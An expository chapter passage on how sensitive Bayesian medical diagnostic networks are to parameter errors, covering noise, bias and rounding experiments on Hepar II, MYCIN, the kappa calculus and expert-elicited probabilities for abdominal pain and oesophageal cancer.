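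The number of places moved measures disagreement with the original network, whether or not that network was right. The mechanic loses nothing if parts 4 and 5 change places, but if parts 1 and 2 do, her chance of starting with the faulty part falls from 0.40 to 0.29, assuming the original posteriors are correct. Measuring how often noise leads to a wrong diagnosis requires cases whose true diagnosis is known.

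### Eight networks and their patients

Onisko and Druzdzel ran such a test on Hepar II and seven smaller medical networks. Hepar II covers 11 liver diseases and 61 findings. Its graph came from about 50 hours of interviews with three specialists, including 40 hours with the liver specialist in Warsaw. Its 2,139 parameters came from the records of 699 patients at a Warsaw clinic, where examination of liver tissue had confirmed the diagnoses. The experiment therefore simulates an expert's imprecision by adding noise to estimates from data, rather than using an expert's own estimates.

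Published medical networks almost never come with the patient records needed to test them. Onisko and Druzdzel therefore took seven public data sets from the University of California, Irvine, and used software to learn the graph and parameters of a network from each. The table lists all eight networks. The last column gives the share of patients with the most common diagnosis, which *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* (Onisko and Druzdzel, 2024) lists for six of the data sets.

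| Network | Patients | Variables | Parameters | Possible diagnoses | Most common diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepar II | 699 | 70 | 2,139 | 11 | – |
| Spect Heart | 267 | 23 | 290 | 2 | 79.4% |
| Lymphography | 148 | 19 | 300 | 4 | 54.5% |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 20 | 465 | 2 | 79.2% |
| Primary Tumor | 339 | 18 | 877 | 20 | 24.8% |
| Acute Inflammation | 120 | 8 | 97 | 4 | – |
| Cardiotocography | 2,126 | 22 | 534 | 3 | 77.8% |
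| Breast Cancer | 286 | 10 | 200 | 2 | 70.3% |

They used leave-one-out testing. For Hepar II, they set one patient aside, estimated the parameters from the other 698, added noise and diagnosed that patient. They repeated this for every patient, with new noise each time. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of patients for whom the most probable diagnosis was correct.

In a repeat of the 1996 measurement on Hepar II, the average probability of the true disease rose even though the ranking of diseases changed within individual patients. This can happen because Hepar II allows a patient to have several diseases at once, so their probabilities need not add up to 1 and can all rise together. Suppose the true disease has a posterior of 0.30 and its nearest rival 0.20. Noise changes these to 0.60 and 0.40 in half of the runs, and to 0.25 and 0.50 in the other half. The average for the true disease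 rises to 0.425, but the network now ranks the wrong disease first in half of the runs.

### Accuracy under noise

Accuracy fell as the noise increased in all eight networks. The 2024 experiment used only σ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so it could not show where between 0 and 0.5 the losses begin. The evidence on small errors comes mainly from an earlier study by Onisko and Druzdzel. *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy* tested 30 noise levels on Hepar II, in steps of 0.1. Without noise, the network ranked the true disease first for about 60% of the patients and among the top four for about 84%. Noise reduced accuracy only minimally below a σ of roughly 0.2, and the losses grew steadily above that level. Three of the networks learned from public data also lost little accuracy at small values of σ.

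The table shows what noise of σ = 0.2 permits in an expert's answers.

| Correct probability | Two-thirds of answers lie between | 95% of answers lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 and 0.016 | 0.004 and 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 and 0.15 | 0.04 and 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 and 0.61 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 and 0.86 | 0.62 and 0.91 |

An expert who mistakes 0.1 for 0.15 is therefore precise enough, and about a hundred of Hepar II's 2,139 parameters could lie outside the wider range. But the oncologist's interval of 0.6 to 0.9 corresponds to a σ of at least 0.24. If all her answers were that vague, the network would be just outside the region where noise has almost no effect on the number of correct diagnoses.

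Noise of σ = 0.2 had little effect on Hepar II's accuracy, yet noise of σ = 0.1 changed the order of suspects in one of the aircraft networks. These results are compatible because a changed diagnosis is not always a worse one. For example, among 100 patients whose leading disease has a correct posterior of 0.45 and its rival 0.35, the expected number of correct diagnoses is 45. If noise reverses the order for 40 of them, that number falls only to 41, which is another example of the flat maximum.

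The tolerance may be narrower for a network that is nearly always right, such as Pathfinder, the lymph network, because a changed diagnosis is then almost always a mistake. The table gives more results from Ng and Abramson's second study, with the noise levels converted to base-10 log-odds. They also ran Pathfinder with equal priors for all 63 diseases.

| σ | Correct with the expert's priors | Correct with equal priors |
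|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| 0.02 | 95.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.04 | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| 0.11 | 90.3% | 84.0% |

With the expert's priors, Pathfinder lost 8 percentage points at σ = 0.11, well within the range that Hepar II tolerated. This loss is only about five of the 60 cases, which were textbook examples rather than ordinary patients, but it is enough to show that a σ of 0.2 is not a safe limit for every network.

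### Which parameters matter most

Onisko and Druzdzel added noise separately to Hepar II's variables for medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and diseases. Noise in the laboratory tests reduced accuracy most, and noise in the disease variables was also important. They explain that laboratory results are strong evidence, whereas a patient's history and a physical examination are more subjective.

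The differences were rather small, though, and part of them may reflect the number of variables in each group. The test also used only σ = 1 and σ = 2, which produce much larger errors than an expert would usually make. The test is therefore weak evidence about which of an expert's ordinary errors deserve attention.

In four of the learned networks, Onisko and Druzdzel could also test whether the effect of noise depended on a variable's position in the graph. The Markov blanket of a disease consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. Once a doctor has observed all of these, observing any other variable does not change the probability of the disease. Onisko and Druzdzel added noise to the blanket, to everything outside it, or to the whole network. They report that noise in the blanket usually did the most harm.

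Spect Heart was an exception, because noise in its blanket caused almost no loss. The blanket contains only 3 of the network's 23 variables, compared with about half or more in the other three networks, and Onisko and Druzdzel suggest that noise in so few variables cannot do much damage. Primary Tumor did not fit the pattern either, since under symmetric noise, disturbing its blanket did slightly less harm than disturbing the other variables. Only Lymphography and Hepatitis are clear examples of the pattern.

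The blanket may be the wrong group of parameters to test. Suppose a doctor using the cancer network knows everything about a patient except whether she has a brain tumour: she has metastatic cancer, raised calcium, severe headaches and is in a coma. The posterior odds of a tumour are

(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.6) = 0.33

so the posterior is 0.25. The three factors come from the probabilities of a tumour, a coma and headaches. The probabilities of metastatic cancer and raised calcium cancel out, although both variables belong to the tumour's blanket. In general, when a doctor has observed everything else, only the parameters of the disease itself and of its children affect the diagnosis.

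This could explain the exceptions. Onisko and Druzdzel had filled in the missing values in the public data sets, so they could enter every finding. If they did, noise outside the blanket could affect the diagnosis only through the disease's own parameters. A disease is not part of its own blanket, so the experiment may have counted these influential parameters among the "other" ones. A test that grouped the disease with its children would be more informative for a builder deciding which tables to check.

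Which parameters matter also depends on how many findings bear on a diagnosis. In their first Pathfinder study, Ng and Abramson observed that noise easily spoiled the diagnosis of hairy cell leukaemia, because it depends entirely on the presence of hairy cells. Diagnoses that combined many features were more robust. They add that experts are least likely to be wrong about such an obvious sign, so adding the same noise to every probability may make a network look more fragile than it is.

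Priors mattered most in the aircraft networks, where the findings often left several diagnoses plausible. In Pathfinder, replacing the expert's priors with equal ones lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, but replacing the conditional probabilities with random numbers made the network almost unable to tell diseases apart. By contrast, Dawes's linear models still predicted fairly well with random weights because he kept the correct signs, whereas random conditional probabilities can turn evidence for a disease into evidence against it.

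### Small data sets and unequal mistakes

Small samples make it hard to tell a negligible loss from a modest one. With 699 patients and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error of Hepar II's accuracy is 1.9 percentage points. For Lymphography, with 148 patients, it is 3 to 4 points if accuracy is between 60% and 80%. Comparing the networks on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but a loss of one or two points could still go undetected. Acute Inflammation is of little help because its cases are unusually easy. The undisturbed network diagnosed every patient correctly, as most other methods do on those data.

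The parameters are uncertain even before noise is added. If a probability of 0.2 is estimated from 20 patients, its standard error in log-odds is about 0.24, which is already more than the added noise at σ = 0.2. Adding that noise raises the total error only to 0.31. As long as the loss grows with the square of the error, the experiment still gives a fair estimate of how much accuracy the added noise removes, but it can't measure how much the network had already lost because its parameters came from a small sample.

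The software chose the graphs of the seven learned networks using all the patients, including those the networks later diagnosed. A reviewer suggested using separate patients for the two steps. Onisko and Druzdzel replied that the data sets were too small to split, and that a graph fitted too closely to the data would only make the undisturbed network a better standard. Their reply is reasonable for measuring a decline in accuracy, but the starting accuracy may be higher than it would be for new patients, which could make the decline look steeper.

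The noise model has limits too. Every parameter received independent noise with the same σ, but an expert is surer of some answers than others and may repeat the same mistake. The noise was also slightly weaker than the stated σ, because Onisko and Druzdzel disturbed every probability of a variable and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no variable with both probabilities at 0.5, the independent disturbances partly cancel in the rescaling, and the remaining noise is about 30% smaller than σ. For probabilities near 0 or 1, there is almost no reduction.

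A different noisy network diagnosed each patient, so the accuracy is an average over hundreds of networks. A clinic has only one network, with the same errors for every patient. An unlucky set of errors could make that network noticeably less accurate than the average.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In the Spect Heart data, a network that always gave the most common diagnosis would be right for 79.4% of the patients and wrong for the other 55. Onisko and Druzdzel consider accuracy a suitable measure for their noise experiments because noise also changes the priors, so any diagnosis can become the most probable. That addresses the concern that a noisy network would keep choosing the most common diagnosis, but not the fact that some mistakes are more serious than others. For a doctor who considers missing a serious disease much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, noise that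 lowers accuracy by one percentage point could be harmless or dangerous, depending on which patients it affects.

### The measure or the kind of network

Onisko and Druzdzel give two explanations for why their results differ from those of 1996, and they think the choice of measure matters more. Their own test on Hepar II supports this, since the measure alone was enough to produce the conflict. The same kind of noise in the same network raised the average probability of the true disease but reduced the number of correct diagnoses.

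Their second explanation is that the CPCS networks consisted of noisy-OR variables, while the learned networks contained none. Van der Gaag and colleagues likewise note that the 1996 networks had relatively simple graphs. The aircraft results make the noisy-OR explanation less convincing, because one of those networks was highly sensitive even though it had leak probabilities, which belong to noisy-OR and similar models. But that sensitivity came mainly from the priors, and noise in the leaks had little effect, so the noisy-OR may still protect a network against errors in the noisy-OR parameters.

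A third difference is the strength of the evidence, which matters because noise hardly changes a diagnosis that is nearly certain. With all the findings entered, the CPCS networks gave nearly certain diagnoses for their simulated patients, whereas Hepar II ranked the true disease first for only about 60% of its real patients.

Onisko and Druzdzel concluded in the earlier study that Bayesian networks may be less sensitive to their parameters than people had believed, and in 2024 that the networks may be more sensitive. Both conclusions fit a curve that is nearly flat up to a σ of about 0.2 and then falls. Their earlier conclusion emphasizes the flat part, which is closer to the errors of a careful expert, and the later one emphasizes the fall.

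Nobody appears to have counted correct diagnoses in noisy versions of the CPCS networks, which would separate the effect of the measure from that of the model. In November 2024, Onisko and Druzdzel knew of no other group that had followed up their noise experiments, and no replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for a tolerance near σ = 0.2 therefore still comes mainly from one research group's work with Hepar II.

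## Overconfidence, underconfidence and rounding

Symmetric noise is as likely to raise a probability as to lower it, but an expert may be consistently overconfident or underconfident, and nearly everyone rounds. Onisko and Druzdzel simulated these habits in Hepar II, the liver network from Warsaw, and in networks learned from public data, again counting correct diagnoses.

### Simulating a biased expert

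Their simulation changes two probabilities in each distribution, the smallest, p_S, and the largest, p_L. An overconfident expert makes the smallest one smaller still and adds the difference to the largest:

log-odds of new p_S = log-odds of p_S − |noise|

new p_L = p_L + (p_S − new p_S)

Here |noise| is the size of a normal random error with standard deviation σ, ignoring its sign. An underconfident expert takes from the largest and gives to the smallest:

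log-odds of new p_L = log-odds of p_L − |noise|

new p_S = p_S + (p_L − new p_L)

Onisko and Druzdzel first tried this on four networks, with σ up to 3, and later on eight, with σ up to 2. In every network, overconfidence reduced accuracy least and underconfidence most, with symmetric noise in between. In the later experiment, the loss from overconfidence was minimal. Druzdzel and Onisko had already found, in *The Impact of Overconfidence Bias on Practical Accuracy of Bayesian Network Models*, that the advantage of overconfidence on Hepar II is greatest when the noise is very large. They suggest, as a "wild speculation", that this may be why people tend to be overconfident rather than underconfident.

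### Equal σ, unequal disturbance

The formulas do not treat the two biases alike. Suppose a blood test comes out high with probability 0.90, normal with 0.09 and low with 0.01, and the random draw is 1 in log-odds. (At σ = 1, about a third of draws are at least that large.)

| | High | Normal | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Overconfident | 0.909 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| Underconfident | 0.474 | 0.090 | 0.436 |

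The overconfident version moves 0.009 of probability from one outcome to another, and no draw could move more than 0.01. The underconfident version moves 0.426. A slightly larger draw would make the low result the most probable of the three, which would be a mistake about the test rather than underconfidence. Overconfidence can never cause this mistake, because it only adds to the probability that was already the largest.

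For a yes-or-no variable, the two formulas shift the log-odds by the same amount in opposite directions, so the comparison looks fairer. A draw of 0.5 turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.93 with the overconfident formula and 0.56 with the underconfident one. But the underconfident shift can still push a probability past 0.5, and at σ = 1 it does this to a parameter of 0.8 more than half the time.

Overshooting matters most when it turns evidence for a disease into evidence against it. The table gives the chance of this, calculated from the formulas, for two kinds of finding. The noise in the probability of the finding when the disease is present is independent of the noise in its probability when the disease is absent.

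| Probability of the finding with and without the disease | σ | Overconfident | Symmetric | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 20% | 63% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 1 | 23% | 34% | 23% |

For the common finding, the order matches the one Onisko and Druzdzel observed, and the gap widens with σ as it did in Hepar II. For the rarer finding, overconfidence and underconfidence do equal harm, and symmetric noise does the most. The ranking may therefore result more from the formulas and the kinds of findings in their networks than from overconfidence being generally safer, and it doesn't need an evolutionary explanation.

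A reviewer suggested to Onisko and Druzdzel that the result is related to entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Underconfident parameters do have higher entropy and so carry less information, but this describes a consistent bias, which need not reduce accuracy.

### The right disease with the wrong probability

Take a disease with a prior probability of 0.5 and a set of independent findings, each of which occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without. A consistently overconfident expert says 0.9 and 0.1 for every finding. A consistently underconfident one says 0.7 and 0.3. All three networks diagnose the disease exactly when more findings are present than absent, so they make the same diagnoses and have the same accuracy. Their posteriors are another matter:

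| Findings present minus findings absent | Underconfident | Correct | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.941 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.9961 | 0.99985 |

In the last row, the chance that the patient doesn't have the disease is 1 in 257. The overconfident network gives 1 in 6,562. The diagnosis is the same, but that figure would mislead a surgeon deciding whether one more test is worthwhile.

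Overconfidence can be more dangerous than underconfidence when the cutoff for treatment is low. Suppose again that missing the disease is a thousand times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above about 0.001. If four more findings are absent than present, the correct posterior is 0.0039 and she should treat. The overconfident network gives 0.00015, so she sends the patient home, while the underconfident network gives 0.033, so she treats. Underconfidence will also make her treat some patients needlessly, but under this assumption that mistake is much less harmful than missing the disease.

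Diagnostic accuracy does not measure any of this. Onisko and Druzdzel conclude that overconfidence "appears to be safer", but only in terms of the resulting accuracy. They also mention an alternative simulation, suggested to them by someone else, that would fit a logistic curve to each probability table and change its slope. This would better represent the consistent expert in this example, who exaggerates everything by a similar amount. It would probably make underconfidence look less harmful, because a flatter curve never reverses the direction of the evidence.

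### Rounding Hepar II

Rounding is easier to simulate. Onisko and Druzdzel divided the scale from 0 to 1 into n equal intervals and rounded each of Hepar II's 2,139 parameters to an endpoint of an interval. With ten intervals the permitted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and with one interval they are only 0 and 1. The probabilities in a distribution must still add up to 1, so a parameter sometimes has to be rounded to the second-nearest permitted value. With five intervals, for instance, two probabilities of 0.5 become 0.4 and 0.6.

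They then repeated the test after replacing every zero that rounding created with a small probability ε and subtracting ε from the probability of the most probable outcome in the same distribution. The last two columns of the table give the diagnostic accuracy.

| Intervals | Parameters rounded to 0 | Plain rounding | Zeros replaced by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 10 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
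| 5 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 35% | 23.0% | 56.9% |
| 3 | 41% | 13.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding probabilities to the nearest 10% halved the number of correct diagnoses, from about 416 of the 699 patients to 206. Replacing the zeros with a small value ε restored nearly all of the lost correct diagnoses, and it made little difference whether ε was 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001.

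Rounding with ε to ten intervals made little difference to the network's performance. It misdiagnosed about nine more patients than with a hundred intervals, which is well within the sampling error. Onisko and Druzdzel write that even a single interval "barely affected" performance, but this understates the loss, because the network then misdiagnosed about 81 more patients than with a hundred. The loss is similar if a doctor looks at the four most probable diseases instead of one. That list included the true disease for 84.4% of patients with a hundred intervals, 82.3% with ten and 74.4% with one. Still, it is striking that a network with eleven diseases is right almost half the time when every parameter is either "nearly never" or "nearly always".

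Rounding with ε is a form of overconfidence because it makes small probabilities smaller and adds the difference to the largest. This helps explain why rounding does so little harm. Rounding a parameter from 0.04 to 0.001 changes its log-odds by 1.6, eight times the σ of 0.2 at which symmetric noise begins to reduce Hepar II's accuracy.

In the single-interval network, the probability of a patient's record for each disease is roughly ε raised to the power of the number of values that the network considers unlikely. For any small ε, the most probable disease is therefore usually the one that leaves the fewest unlikely values. This would explain why the results were similar with ε at 0.01 and 0.0001.

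### Why a zero can never be revised

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each finding, so a single ratio of zero makes the odds zero, and no later finding can change them.

Suppose the prior odds of a disease are 1 to 1, and a patient has ten findings that each favour it by 4 to 1. The posterior odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. She also has an eleventh finding, which occurs in 4% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without. Its likelihood ratio is 0.2, so the odds fall to about 210,000 to one and the diagnosis is still practically certain. Rounding to the nearest 10% turns the 4% into 0 and leaves the 20% unchanged. The likelihood ratio is now 0, and the network rules out the disease. Replacing the zero with 0.001 gives a ratio of 0.005 and odds of about 5,200 to one, which are too low but still lead to the right treatment.

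The rounded network rules out a patient's actual disease if even one finding has a value to which it assigns zero probability given that disease. This is more likely when the patient has many findings. If each of 61 independent findings had a 1% chance of taking such a value, 46% of patients would have at least one. Sometimes the findings rule out every disease, and the network then has to divide zero by zero and cannot produce a diagnosis.

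Rounding to the nearest 1% also created 116 zeros, without a visible loss. Most of those parameters were below 0.005, so they describe events that happen to fewer than one patient in 200. Zeros do damage when they replace the probabilities of events that a clinic sees every month.

Onisko and Druzdzel report the same pattern for three of the networks learned from public data. For some of these, however, a network ruined by rounding can still have fairly high accuracy. In Cardiotocography, which assesses unborn babies from heart-rate recordings, the three diagnoses have prior probabilities of 0.78, 0.14 and 0.08. Plain rounding to a single interval turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the network gives the most common diagnosis in every case for which it can compute one. Onisko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure on the Accuracy*, found that a version with no arrows, which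 cannot use any findings, was right for 78% of the cases because it also always gives the most common diagnosis.

### Coarser numbers in MYCIN

The rounding experiment was modeled on earlier work with MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN used about 500 if-then rules instead of a Bayesian network. Most rules had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the rule's conditions supported its conclusion. Two positive factors X and Y for the same conclusion combined to X + Y(1 − X), so 0.8 and 0.2 gave 0.84.

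In 1979, Clancey and Cooper tested how much MYCIN's certainty factors mattered. The program stored them on a scale of 1,000 steps. The researchers rounded every factor to the nearest point on a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984), a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on MYCIN, reports the results.

| Intervals | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
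|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even with two intervals, which allowed only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs. The chapter attributes this as much to medicine as to the program, because one antibiotic often covers several organisms. This is another flat maximum, since the list of suspected organisms changed much more readily than the choice of drugs. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were also short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so errors had little chance to build up.

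Unlike a probability of 0, a certainty factor of 0 rules nothing out, so MYCIN did not collapse at ten intervals as Hepar II did. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* treats the factors as transformations of the likelihood ratio. On that reading, a factor of 0 corresponds to a ratio of 1, or no evidence either way, so rounding a weak rule to 0 only discards the rule.

A certainty factor of 1 resembles a zero probability, because once a conclusion reaches it, the combining formula keeps it there unless contrary evidence has a factor of −1. Experts had mostly chosen factors near 0.8 and 0.2, and of the five scales, only the coarsest rounds 0.8 to 1 and 0.2 to 0. So the sudden change at two intervals probably came less from coarseness itself than from treating strong evidence as conclusive and ignoring weak evidence. But the test used only ten cases, and it measured agreement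 with the original MYCIN, not whether either version was right.

### Orders of magnitude instead of numbers

If rough numbers are good enough, an expert might not need to give numbers at all. The kappa calculus replaces each probability with a whole-number rank, its order of magnitude. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, give a probability p the rank k when

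ε^(k+1) < p ≤ ε^k

With ε = 0.1, probabilities above 0.1 have rank 0, those from 0.1 down to just above 0.01 have rank 1, and so on. A probability of zero has infinite rank. Ranks are added where probabilities would be multiplied, and the rank of "A or B" is the smaller of the two ranks. The calculation is exact only for infinitely small ε, so it is an approximation for any practical value.

Unlike ordinary rounding, this scale preserves differences between small probabilities but loses them between moderate ones. It separates 0.04 from 0.0004, and both from 0, but does not separate 0.2 from 0.8 when ε is 0.1. Hepar II with a single interval is, in effect, a network of this type with only the ranks 0 and 1. The drop in its diagnostic accuracy from 59.5% to 47.9% therefore shows roughly how much accuracy such a scheme can lose on real patients.

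Darwiche and Goldszmidt tested the calculus on a network for a car that won't start, using all eight combinations of readings for the fuel gauge, the lights and whether the engine turns over. With ε = 0.2, the ranks put six possible faults in the same order as the probabilities did, apart from ties. With ε = 0.02, the two leading faults changed places in three of the eight cases. The ranks were less reliable for strength of belief than for order. In a chain of variables where each has a probability of 0.8 of being true if the previous one is true and 0.2 if not, knowing that the first is true gives the second a probability of 0.8, the third 0.68 and the sixth only 0.54. The ranks give the same degree of belief for all of them, however long the chain.

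Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, ran a larger test on a car network with twelve possible faults. They made 116 cases by giving each fault its most typical findings, then removing them one at a time, starting with the most expensive to obtain. To turn the qualitative method's ranks into probabilities, they divided the probability equally among the most plausible faults. On average, the numerical and qualitative methods both gave the true fault a probability of about 0.15 with one finding and 0.47 with all ten.

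They then raised the prior odds of every fault by factors of up to 1,000. The two methods performed almost identically up to an average prior of about 0.03, but at 0.09 the ranks did much worse. Henrion and colleagues conclude that order-of-magnitude probabilities suit machines, whose parts rarely fail, and perhaps areas of medicine in which every disease has a prior below 1%.

The drop probably occurs where it does because the most common fault moved from rank 1 to rank 0. With ε set at 0.1, that fault's prior of 0.09 was just inside rank 1 when the average prior was 0.03. At the next step its prior was 0.23, which is rank 0, so the scheme ranked the fault as entirely plausible before anyone had looked at the car. A smaller average prior would not help a network in which one fault is common.

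The score, the average probability assigned to the true fault, also makes the rank-based scheme look better than it is, for the same reason it was misleading in the noise experiments. With ten findings, the set of plausible faults had 1.21 members on average, so the scheme usually assigned a probability of 1 to a single fault. To score 0.47, it must have excluded the true fault about half the time. The numerical network got the same score with probabilities that reflected the uncertainty of the diagnosis.

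### Signs without sizes

A purely qualitative network goes further, using no numbers and recording only whether one variable makes another more or less probable. It therefore cannot weigh one finding against another, and Henrion and colleagues point out that its answer is uninformative whenever the evidence conflicts.

The cancer network shows how quickly that happens. Suppose a patient is in a coma but has had no severe headaches. The coma has probability 0.8 if the patient has a brain tumour and 0.28 if not, while the absence of headaches has probability 0.2 with a tumour and 0.4 without. Together these findings multiply the odds of a tumour by about 1.4, which raises its probability from 0.08 to 0.11. With only a plus for the coma and a minus for the absence of headaches, a doctor can't tell whether the probability has risen or fallen. Ranks with ε = 0.1 don't help, because all four probabilities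 are above 0.1 and so have the same rank. Rough numbers are enough, because rounding 0.28 to 0.3 changes the answer only from 0.111 to 0.104, which is still above 0.08.

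## Errors made by real experts and by language models

The noise experiments added an independent random error to each parameter. Real errors often have a common cause. A hospital doctor may overestimate how often severe symptoms occur in every disease because she sees mostly severe cases. A language model may give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 in every table it fills in. Errors like these do not cancel out, so they can do more harm than random errors of the same size.

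### How shared errors add up

Errors in evidence weight add up when they all favour the same disease, and partly cancel when they are independent. If an expert overstates the weight of each of ten independent findings by 0.1, the posterior odds are ten times too high. If the ten errors are instead independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10 = 0.32, so together they typically multiply or divide the odds by about two.

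If the correct posterior is 0.2, the shared error raises it to 0.71. The independent errors usually leave it between 0.11 and 0.34 and push it above 0.5 only about 3% of the time.

Most real errors lie between these two cases. If n errors each have a standard deviation of s, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is

s × √(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

The table gives the typical factor by which the posterior odds are wrong when s is 0.1.

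| Correlation between errors | 10 findings | 40 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 180 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

Even a weak correlation between errors matters when there are many findings. Independent errors add up more slowly than the evidence does, so additional findings protect a diagnosis against them, but a fully shared error grows as fast as the evidence. If each finding favours the true disease by 0.05 on average, and the shared error adds 0.1 per finding in favour of a rival, the network gives the wrong diagnosis after ten findings and gives it with more confidence after forty.

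Some shared errors are harmless. If an expert overstates the frequency of a symptom by the same factor for every disease, the likelihood ratios for the symptom's presence don't change. If she exaggerates all the evidence in proportion, like the consistently overconfident expert described earlier, the posteriors become too extreme, but the ranking of the diseases can stay the same. Errors are dangerous when they affect one disease differently from the others.

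For example, a surgeon may picture a textbook case of appendicitis. Suppose each of ten classic signs occurs in 70% of patients with appendicitis, but she says 85% for all of them. Her numbers for the other diseases are correct. Each sign that is present then counts too much in favour of appendicitis, by a factor of 1.21, and each sign that is absent counts twice as much against it as it should. This helps the network recognise appendicitis in an easy case, where all ten signs are present, because the odds are seven times too high. But it makes difficult cases harder to recognise. The average patient with appendicitis has seven signs, and her odds are half what they should be. With five signs, the odds are too low by a factor of twelve.

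### Clinicians' estimates for abdominal pain

In the early 1970s, surgeons in Leeds tested whether a diagnostic program could use doctors' estimates instead of its usual probabilities, which came from a survey of patients. The program applied Bayes' rule to a patient's history and physical examination to compute the probabilities of seven common causes of acute abdominal pain. Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes the work and its later history.

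With survey data, the program did better than even the most senior clinicians in a trial of 304 patients. Leaper, Horrocks, Staniland and de Dombal then collected clinicians' estimates of the same probabilities and found that the program performed significantly worse with them (*British Medical Journal*, 1972). They concluded that large surveys of patients were still necessary.

This is direct evidence against the idea that any experienced doctor's numbers are good enough, but it is hard to compare with the simulations because Hasman does not give the two accuracies. Accuracy could have dropped because the clinicians' errors were shared, or because they were independent but had a σ above about 0.2, the level at which Hepar II, the liver network from Warsaw, began to lose accuracy. Telling these apart would require comparing each estimate with its survey figure to see whether the errors are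 in the same direction.

Other evidence suggests that doctors' errors often lean toward overconfidence. Hasman cites a study of a computer system for treating fractures, in which junior doctors first said how certain they were of their diagnoses. They were more than 90% confident but right in less than 60% of cases. The difference between 90% and 60% is almost 0.8 in base-10 log-odds. However, these doctors were judging their own diagnoses, which is a different task from filling in a probability table.

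Probabilities estimated from survey data can also have shared errors when the program is used outside the hospital where the data came from. When the Leeds program moved to other hospitals, the researchers found that local doctors understood some of the terms differently, which can change the conditional probabilities. Hospitals also receive different mixes of patients, which changes the priors. Either error affects all of a hospital's patients in the same way. The Leeds team had tried to prevent misunderstandings by leaving out any item that clinicians interpreted differently and defining the rest precisely, but doctors elsewhere still needed training to use the program well.

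### The oesophageal cancer network

The Dutch network for cancer of the oesophagus is a better-documented case. Its builders had too few patient records to estimate the probabilities, so they obtained them from two oncologists and then used the records to test the network. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes the 900 probabilities in the part of the network that determines the stage of the cancer.

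The oncologists discussed each question together and marked one agreed answer on the scale of words and percentages described earlier. The scale had seven labelled points, from "(almost) impossible" at 0% through "improbable" at 15%, "uncertain" at 25% and "fifty-fifty" at 50%, up to "(almost) certain" at 100%. The oncologists needed only five interviews of about two hours each. The interviewers did most of the work, spending about ten hours preparing for each interview and two to five hours processing the answers.

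This method has at least three possible sources of shared error. The first is the scale. Of the answers the oncologists gave directly, 63% fell exactly on a labelled point, but this drops to 20% if zeros and ones are excluded. The oncologists also took "improbable", which the scale puts at 15%, to mean 5% or less, because doctors in their field avoid the word "impossible" when they talk to patients. They could see the percentages on the scale and said that this caused no difficulty, but an expert who relied on the words alone would have given many small probabilities as 15%.

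The second is the large number of zeros and ones, which made up 412 of the probabilities, or 46%. The variable for the stage accounts for 144 of them, and these are correct by definition because the depth and spread of the tumour determine the stage. That leaves 268 among the other 756 probabilities. Some of these must describe real impossibilities. But the scale had no labelled point between 0 and 15%, and the oncologists never seemed to want to express a probability very close to 0 or 1, so they probably gave some rare events a probability of zero. The rounding experiments suggest that such zeros can do more damage than ordinary imprecision, and adding noise to the log-odds cannot produce them.

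The third is a shortcut that the oncologists came up with themselves. They would describe one group of patients in full and then say, for instance, that patients with ulcerating tumours were "10% worse off" than those with polypoid ones. The builders took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth of invasion would move to the next depth. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for the four depths in polypoid tumours would thus become 0.27, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.13 in ulcerating ones. The builders computed 241 of the 900 probabilities this way, so a mistake about the first group could carry over to the second.

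The shortcut does not seem to have made the numbers much worse, though the evidence is weak because the samples were small. The builders could check 23 pairs of starting and derived distributions against patient records. The starting distribution differed significantly from the records in 8 pairs and the derived one in 10, including 3 pairs in which both differed. If the mistakes had been unrelated, both would have differed in about 3.5 pairs on average.

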